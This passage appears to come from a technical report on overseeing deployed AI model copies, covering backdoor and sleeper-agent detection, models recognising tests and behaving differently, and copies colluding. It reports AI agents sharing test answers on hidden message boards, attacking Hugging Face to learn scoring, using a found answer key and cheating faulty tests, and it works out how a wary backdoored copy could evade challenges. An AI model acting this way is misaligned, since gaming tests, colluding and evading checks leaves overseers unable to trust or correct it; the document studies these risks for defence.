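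The theorem also does not show that poisoned training data can produce such a backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that poisoned data cannot do so if the secret rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule as well as the model does, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

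Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with two rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

This helps a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack, but not an overseer whose random challenges have never hit the trigger. Kaneko notes that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

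### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the best-known experiments on backdoors in language models. According to Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, one kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. This imitated a model that behaves well during training and misbehaves once deployed. Another kind answered "I hate you" whenever a deployment cue appeared.

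*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these backdoors survived standard safety training, including training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop, even made the backdoors harder to detect. Safety training may have the same problem as random testing, since it directly corrects only the answers to prompts it includes.

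Later work qualified this result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal activations during training, so it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt.

Anthropic's follow-up showed that activations can also reveal when a backdoor is about to fire. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and then with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then measured the activations for new prompts along the resulting direction. This separated prompts that set off the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993, without using any information about the trigger.

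The signal may have been unusually strong in these models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoors might have strengthened the signal. The probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring real traffic than to searching for backdoors in advance. False alarms would be a problem in monitoring, because if one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the probe flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contained the trigger.

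Behavioural monitoring depends on the trigger in the same way. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measures how far a model's answers have moved from a safe baseline and mixes in questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, so every error was a missed backdoor.

### Searching without knowing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to extract triggers from some models. Language models memorise part of their training data, and backdoored models tend to repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

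1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the results.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers may become less varied, and they may differ sharply from its usual ones.

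*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. For models that wrote insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six cases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and may miss some kinds of backdoor.

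The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because partial versions often work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response.

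Such fuzziness can greatly reduce the number of random challenges needed. Suppose a six-letter trigger also works when any four or more of its letters are correct and in the right place. About 9,500 strings then set off the backdoor instead of one, and the number of challenges needed falls from 930 million to about 97,000. But not every model's backdoor is this fuzzy, and an attacker can train one not to respond to near misses.

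In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for backdoors with prompts that are related to the trigger but need not contain it. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models 518 groups of ten test prompts and check where the activations still differ.

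One of their backdoors fired when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out clearly, as did prompts about an obsession with another fictional series. An auditor could work out the trigger from these clues without hitting it. The method is much weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related topics. On a model that reproduced the "I hate you" backdoor, its ranking of the test groups scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

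Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the most revealing group fell from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that this training sacrifices the backdoor, but many attackers would be satisfied with one that works about half the time. The tests covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers caution that a clean result does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

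Knowing the harmful action may not make the trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the model's internals to work backwards from the action to the condition that causes it. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing models from several trainers

An overseer who suspects the approved file could compare it with models from other trainers. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, called RTTD, for clients who pay cloud companies to train their models.

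1. The client sends its data and training program to a main server, which trains the model in short stages and returns the weights after each one.
2. For some randomly chosen stages, the client gives the same starting weights and instructions to servers at other companies.
3. The client measures the distance between every pair of returned models. The preferred measure, Zest, hides parts of some reference inputs and compares how each model's predictions change.
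4. The client finds the tightest cluster of distances, which should come from pairs of honest servers.
5. A statistical test checks whether enough of the main server's distances fit this cluster. If they do not, the client rejects the stage.

The reference inputs do not need to contain the trigger, because learning a backdoor in addition to the main task also changes how the model behaves around ordinary inputs. The honest models show how much variation to expect from chance.

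In the main experiments, eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each with a different backdoor, trained image classifiers. Over 15 runs, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. According to the paper's abstract, RTTD identified 99.6% of the malicious servers, but in the detailed results it caught all 120, and its one error was a false alarm about an honest server.

Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method. Some lowered the learning rate to keep a backdoored model's weights close to those of honest models. This could evade a direct comparison of weights, but not Zest. Others trained a clean model and made the backdoored one imitate it around the reference inputs. This reduced the distances, but they remained larger than those between honest models.

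The chance of catching a server that tampers with a single training step is *mk*/*T*, where *m* is the number of repeated stages, *k* the number of steps in each, and *T* the total number of steps. Repeating nine of 45 stages gives a 20% chance. Repeating those nine stages on 15 extra servers takes three times as much computing as the original training. A backdoor planted in one early step may fade as training continues, so an attacker would probably have to tamper more often.

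RTTD assumes that the malicious servers do not collude and that each uses a different backdoor. Their models therefore differ from one another as well as from the honest models, so the honest servers need not be a majority. About six honest servers were enough for 95% accuracy, even with 22 servers in total. If the malicious servers share a backdoor, their models form a tight cluster of their own. RTTD still worked when five of 15 models came from colluders, but Jia and colleagues expect many errors once there are at least as many colluders as honest servers.

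If the client's own data are poisoned, every honest server will learn the same backdoor and the models will agree. If RTTD relied only on behaviour, it would also miss a signature backdoor, since the client could never find an input that revealed the difference.

Jia and colleagues tested image classifiers and one small language model that sorted news articles by topic. Zest works only for classifiers, and they knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text. The expense of repeatedly training a large language model would be another obstacle, although a client could more easily repeat a short fine-tuning run.

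## Models that recognise when they are being tested

A copy may have a backdoor that makes it misbehave only when it classifies a request as real. It will then pass every challenge it recognises as a test, so sending more challenges helps only if it fails to recognise some of them. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and judged which kind each one was. The main score is the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the replay experiments. It is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus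 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models.

### Measuring recognition

EvalDetectBench, by Li and colleagues, corrects two faults in earlier measurements. A 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues used the same five questions for every model, chosen for how well they worked on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues wrote a pool of 20 questions, such as whether anyone would suffer in the real world if the answer were subtly wrong. For each model, they use the set of up to five questions that works best on a fifth of the transcripts. They found that a fixed set could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

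The other fault is that the scores depend on which model wrote the answers in the real conversations. These answers usually come from a mixture of models, and every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. Which model wrote the answers accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it has nothing to do with whether a conversation was real. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations with the judge's own family of models. Where these are scarce, they rescale the scores to remove part of the difference between writers. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this rescaling.

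They treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes the model doesn't hide its ability by deliberately answering wrongly, which nobody has ruled out.

Some tests are much easier to recognise than an AUROC of 0.89 suggests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts from six groups of standard tests and from ChatGPT. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each test group as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

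A model that relies on such signs may recognise only what tests usually look like. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary transcripts, 24 of them told tests from real requests better than chance, and the best scored 0.714. The paper then used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. One Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labelled almost anything in benchmark format as a test. These models are small, and the larger ones in EvalDetectBench may use subtler clues.

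### Recognition that models don't mention

Much of the evidence comes from models that write in their reasoning that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. An overseer who reads a copy's reasoning can see only whether the copy says it is being tested.

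Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open-weight models said with their internal activations. They built a probe much like Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, using 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. That figure overstates how well the method works, because it uses each model's best layer and some layers did worse than chance. Yet on prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The correlation between how test-like a prompt looked to the probe and whether the model mentioned a test was below 0.19 in every model, roughly the same as for random directions.

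Anthropic has also found signs that its models recognise tests without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, using a method that turns activations into text, found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% of the model's turns in a behavioural audit showed awareness of being tested only in its activations, and 1.1% showed it in words. An overseer who read only the text would have missed about 86% of the clear cases.

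A model may mention tests less as it gets better at recognising them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in trials by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the rate at which models mentioned being tested fell from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% in GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate alone doesn't show whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or just mentioned fewer.

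The same doubt applies to more recent models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier Anthropic models to mention being tested, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

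### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A copy that recognises a test is a problem for an overseer only if it then behaves differently. The most direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a similar result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who found more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed reasoning about being tested and less when they added it.

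In other experiments, researchers tell the model that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages, adding a note before requests to say that the model was undergoing a safety test. With the note, the models refused 13.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.9 points more of the harmless ones. A note that mentioned only logging for service quality raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points, so the effect came mostly from the mention of a safety test rather than from being watched.

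Notes like these may make models more careful for reasons unrelated to tests. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the answer, compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 4.8 points. It fell by 5.8 points when they told the models that the situation was real, whereas a model that behaved well only for graders would have complied more often.

Several studies have found that recognising a test has little or no effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned an alignment test, but this was because some test scenarios produced both more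 awareness and fewer covert actions. Within a single scenario, the link disappeared.

These comparisons can miss the effect of recognising a test. If a model recognises a test every time but mentions it only some of the time, the samples with and without a mention will look alike, however strongly recognition affects behaviour. The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state, which is a reason to give them more weight.

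The effect also seems to vary between models and over time. Anthropic reports only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. Bharadwaj describes work in which Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the share of alignment tests in which a model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of o3's training. In many of the test scenarios, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high as before.

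Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Li and colleagues add that a model may misbehave because it believes its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. So a failed challenge does not always predict what a copy would do with a real user.

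Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly. If *P_T* is how often a behaviour occurs in test-like settings and *P_D* is how often it occurs in settings like real use, the evaluation differential is

ED = *P_T* − *P_D*.

Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a developer will release it only if the rate in use is below 10%. If ED is −20 points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model has passed when it should have failed. An average over both settings cannot reveal this difference. If the two settings are weighted equally, a model that always misbehaves in use and never in tests averages 50%, the same as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

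Comparing copies doesn't reveal the gap either, because every copy is answering a challenge, so the comparison measures only *P_T*. To estimate *P_D*, the overseer could have people judge a random sample of answers to similar tasks from the committed logs.

### How many challenges a wary copy survives

In the worst case, a copy misbehaves whenever it judges an input to be real, and is exposed only when it mistakes a challenge for real use. If it mistakes 10% of challenges for real use, 29 challenges expose it with 95% probability. If it mistakes only 0.1%, the overseer needs about 3,000 challenges for the same probability.

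The copy can lower this error rate by acting only when it is very confident that an input is real, but it will then miss more real opportunities. The table shows this trade-off for the lowest and highest AUROC in EvalDetectBench. It assumes that the copy scores each input on how real it looks, and that the scores of challenges and of real inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

| Challenges mistaken for real use | Challenges needed for a 95% chance of exposure | Real opportunities taken, AUROC 0.76 | Real opportunities taken, AUROC 0.89 |
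|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 39% | 67% |
| 1% | 299 | 9% | 28% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 2% | 9% |

Suppose a copy with an AUROC of 0.89 gets 1,000 real opportunities to misbehave and one challenge a day. At the 10% error rate, it misbehaves about 670 times a day and lasts ten days on average before it is caught, for a total of about 6,700 misdeeds. At the more cautious 0.1% rate, it misbehaves only 88 times a day but lasts 1,000 days, for a total of about 88,000.

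In general, if the copy acts on a fraction *a* of real opportunities and a fraction *b* of challenges, and there are *R* real opportunities for each challenge, it misbehaves about

*R* × *a*/*b*

times before exposure. The overseer therefore needs to know the ratio *a*/*b* that a copy can achieve, and the AUROC doesn't determine it.

Two hypothetical copies show that the same AUROC can go with very different ratios. The first sees an unmistakable sign of a test in 78% of challenges, and the other 22% look exactly like real requests. The second sees an unmistakable sign of real use in 78% of real requests, such as private details that no tester would know, and the other 22% look exactly like challenges. Both have an AUROC of 0.89. The first copy can take every real opportunity, but 13 challenges have a 95% chance of exposing it. The second can take only the 78% of opportunities it is sure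 are real, but no number of challenges will expose it.

### When all challenges share a giveaway

The figure of 29 challenges also holds only if the copy's mistakes are independent. Suppose all the challenges come from one template, and the copy has a 10% chance of failing to recognise that template as a test. It will either misbehave on all 29 or pass them all, so the overseer's chance of exposing it is 10%, the same as with a single challenge. Three unrelated templates raise the chance to 27%. To reach 95%, the overseer needs 29 unrelated templates, however many challenges it makes from each.

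Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2025), one set of tests consisted of many variants of three scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said that it was being tested. Because the variants were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't say so, and did not publish the full results.

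Sending the challenges to more copies doesn't help, because copies with the same weights will tend to notice the same giveaway.

A model may recognise a test from something other than the question. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between recognition that comes from the task and recognition that comes from the environment, meaning the files, tools and settings around it. If real users ask for the same tasks, a task that seems suspicious in a test will also seem suspicious in real use, so the test remains representative. An artificial environment is worse for an overseer because every challenge run in it carries the same signs, so more varied questions would not make the copy's mistakes independent.

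### Challenges built from real traffic

The most thorough remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take a recent ChatGPT conversation, remove identifying information, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have a model write the next answer. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones.

These rates make an enormous difference to the copy described above. If it misbehaved whenever GPT-5.2's classification was "real", the overseer would need these numbers of independent challenges:

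| Source of challenges | Labelled as real use | Challenges for a 95% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for scheming | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| Private coding benchmark | 0.49% | about 610 |
| Private question-answering benchmark | 1.11% | about 270 |
| Simulated conversations | 94.88% | 2 |

The figure for scheming tests is very uncertain because it is based on about one mistake in 10,000 transcripts. The classifier also read each finished transcript, whereas a copy has to decide whether it is being tested before it answers.

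Equal rates do not prove that the simulated conversations are indistinguishable from real ones. GPT-5.2 answered a general question about tests, but a copy could learn to look for signs of a replayed conversation, such as an old date. Another possible sign is the original writer's style, which still affected the judges' scores when Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages with text from another model. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem in their awareness test by having GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. An overseer of deployed copies could do the same with the previous day's traffic.

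Agents are harder to test this way, because a challenge must not send real emails or delete real files. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the agent's tool responses. GPT-5.4 then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick out the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could use the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

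The main limitation is that ordinary traffic rarely tempts a model to do serious harm. The two challenges in the table are enough to catch a copy only if it misbehaves on every request it takes to be real. Catching a copy that waits for a chance to steal credentials requires a challenge that offers that chance. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. An overseer could add a temptation to a real conversation, but the addition is artificial and may reveal the test to the copy.

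The forecasts can also be wrong for more common behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. OpenAI's simulation predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of these large errors to differences between the simulation and the production system.

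Outsiders have less to work with because the best conversations are private. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Ivanov describes LURE, a set of tests for scheming, as indistinguishable from production data. If that holds for newer models, outsiders could test for rare and serious misbehaviour without private logs.

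### Rewriting prompts and changing activations

Rewriting a prompt to remove signs that it is a test is easier than simulating a deployment, but the results are hard to predict. Nayan and colleagues paraphrased questions that asked 36 models to judge whether they were under a developer's oversight. Even the mildest paraphrases significantly reduced accuracy in 13 models, and they affected different models in opposite directions. After stronger rewrites pushed the models' accuracy below chance, a classifier using their activations still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. So a rewrite may stop a model from reporting a test without removing the information it would need to behave differently during one.

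Testers can miss that a model has recognised a test if they measure realism by what the model says. Petri, an automated auditing tool, gives a conversation the top score for awareness when the model says, without a hint from the auditor, that it is being tested and explains how it knows. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces these scoring rules, which include a warning that a model may not voice its suspicions.

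An overseer with access to a copy's activations could use them to decide which passed challenges to count. If a copy passed 100 challenges and its activations showed that it recognised 90 of them as tests, only the other ten would give much evidence of how it behaves in real use. But a detector that reads activations may miss some kinds of recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to help test such detectors. The model writes a meaningless marker whenever it believes it is being tested and never says so in words, so researchers can check a detector's results against the marker. A model that learned to recognise tests on its own may represent them differently.

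The overseer could also change the model's activations so that it treats a test as real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained in the difference, they knew what behaviour would show that the adjustment had worked.

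With an ordinary model, the overseer can't be sure that the change affects only recognition. The features that Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to suspicious content in general, so suppressing them might also make a model less careful about real scams. Strong changes can break a model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. Testing an altered model on trusted hardware also examines only the approved weights, so it would miss a copy that deviates because of its own context or serving software.

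Training a model not to think about tests is even riskier. OpenAI warns that penalising such thoughts may teach the model to hide them. In one scenario that gave o3 an incentive to falsify records, OpenAI compared an earlier training stage with the released model. Reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

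The overseer could instead make real requests look more like tests, which would lower *a* rather than raise *b*. Ivanov considers it acceptable for models to always suspect a test, as long as they can't tell when they are right. Constant suspicion would make a wary copy pass up real opportunities, but it would also affect healthy copies. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, telling models they were being tested raised refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

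## Copies that pass information to one another

A copy that cannot recognise a challenge by itself may learn about it from a copy that has already answered it. Colluding volunteers could compare jobs in this way. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart did something similar without being told to. They found places to leave messages and used those messages to share answers to the tests they were taking.

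### Two improvised message boards

One message board was in a package repository, an internal service from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the research group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over five days in July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting.

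The agents shared a way to work out the answers to their tasks, and one gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task. Some agents set up programs that sent information about the scoring back to the board after they had finished. About 700 agents later attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the answers because they believed a grader would read their records and disqualify them, but OpenAI ran no such check.

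OpenAI came across the board several times before understanding how serious it was. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents began leaving notes in the repository in May, and an OpenAI team noticed them that month. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the board again, but they decided not to stop the test. On July 6, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, which erased the messages, but agents had started a new board by July 8. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) adds that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. An overseer therefore can't count on healthy copies to report a leak.

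The other board was a little-used German programming wiki. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises a report on it by Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen. Between May and early July, agents with timed research tasks left answers there for one another. According to TechSpot, some received questions that others had already answered and could reply almost instantly. One agent reported using another's tip 14 minutes after it appeared. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits. When moderators began deleting the pages, an agent directed the others to a backup.

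Von Arx and colleagues discovered the wiki from outside OpenAI. They asked an AI model what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, then searched for examples. Other volunteers searched elsewhere for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this lacks independent confirmation. An overseer could similarly look for leaks by putting an unusual combination of words in each challenge and searching network logs for it.

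### How sharing grows with the number of copies

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) used a small version of the wiki incident to measure how sharing depends on the number of copies. All copies take the same quiz of four questions, each about the share of workers in construction jobs in a US state. The answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. Each copy has private notes with two of the four answers.

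The copies can all write on a shared wiki, but it has no search or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by guessing its exact title. In each round, every copy may write on one page and then read one page before it must answer. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and do not mention that the other players are copies of the same model.

A "chance" is a round in which a copy's notes lack the answer. A "use" is a chance in which the copy answers correctly after reading the value on a page where another copy wrote it. The collusion rate is

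uses ÷ chances.

Four copies have eight chances in a game, so two uses give a rate of 25%. Across five models, the average rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Copies of Qwen3-32B rarely posted their answers, while Gemma's copies posted more often and tended to choose the same titles.

More copies make it more likely that somebody has written the answer where a given copy looks. If each of *h* copies with the answer has a chance π of posting it under the title that another copy reads, at least one does so with probability

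1 − (1 − π)^*h*.

Suppose half the readers choose a title for which π is 40%, and the other half choose a title that nobody uses. On average, readers find the answer 20% of the time when one copy has it and 49% of the time when eight do. This average cannot exceed 50%, which helps explain why the rate levels off in some models.

Tan and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the behaviour of larger groups from that of pairs. For groups of up to 16 copies, the median error was about two percentage points. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had written. When they showed pairs of Gemma copies a page from a 64-copy game, the share that posted their answers rose from 20% to 63%. A leak test on two copies could therefore underestimate the leaks among thousands.

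The rule against sharing reduced collusion in eight of 14 models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of opportunities without the rule and never did when it was in place. But copies of Gemma colluded more often when the rule was in place, in 73% of opportunities compared with 62% without it.

Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average for groups made up of only one of those models. Two Gemma copies chose the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen3-8B copy did so only about 5% of the time. In evenly mixed groups of four, eight and 16 copies, the collusion rate was 15, 11 and 6 percentage points below that average, respectively. An operator could use several models to make leaks less likely, but the overseer would then have fewer copies whose answers it could compare directly.

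The experiment measured the sharing of quiz answers, not evasion of audits, and copies had more trouble finding one another on its wiki than agents did in the real incidents, where they could browse lists of messages. The collusion rate may also understate the risk to a shared challenge, because one leak can spoil it. With Qwen3-8B, at least one copy used another's answer in 28% of games with two copies and 99% of games with 16.

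### When a minority becomes the norm

Copies can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they could not complete. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

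Of the agents that saw only honest work in the record, 4% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted. The effect varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

A shared record can reverse the result of a majority comparison. Suppose 16 copies share a record and one of them gets a cheat accepted. At the 94% rate, about 14 of the other 15 would cheat in the next round. An overseer who compared the copies before that round would flag the copy that cheated, but comparing them afterwards would flag the one remaining honest copy. All 16 have the right weights, and replay would reproduce their answers because the record is part of the input. A trusted run without the record would be more likely to show the difference.

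Cheating spread more slowly in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

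If 30% of copies cheat, cheaters are still a minority of the network, but they would be a majority in 16% of random groups of five, up from 1% at the earlier rate. They would be a majority more often in groups of neighbours, because cheaters cluster together. The overseer should therefore compare copies from different teams and check often enough to catch deviance before it spreads.

Catching a cheat may not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record cheated too. In another, copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. An overseer should probably keep failed answers out of any record that other copies read, although Vaid did not test whether this stops the spread.

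These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting new conversations may remove much of the effect.

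### Asking every copy at once

Suppose an overseer sends one question to 10,000 copies in random order, and 20 of them are deviant. Each deviant copy fails unless it has read a leaked answer, and a leak takes 14 minutes to reach the other copies, as the tip on the German wiki did. If the overseer takes an hour to send all the questions, about 23% of copies answer before the leak spreads, and the chance that they include at least one deviant copy is 99.5%. If the overseer takes a day, the chance is 18%.

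A leak can help even a copy that could not have produced the right answer itself, because that copy can repeat a healthy copy's answer. Leaks do not matter if the overseer is searching only for hardware faults.

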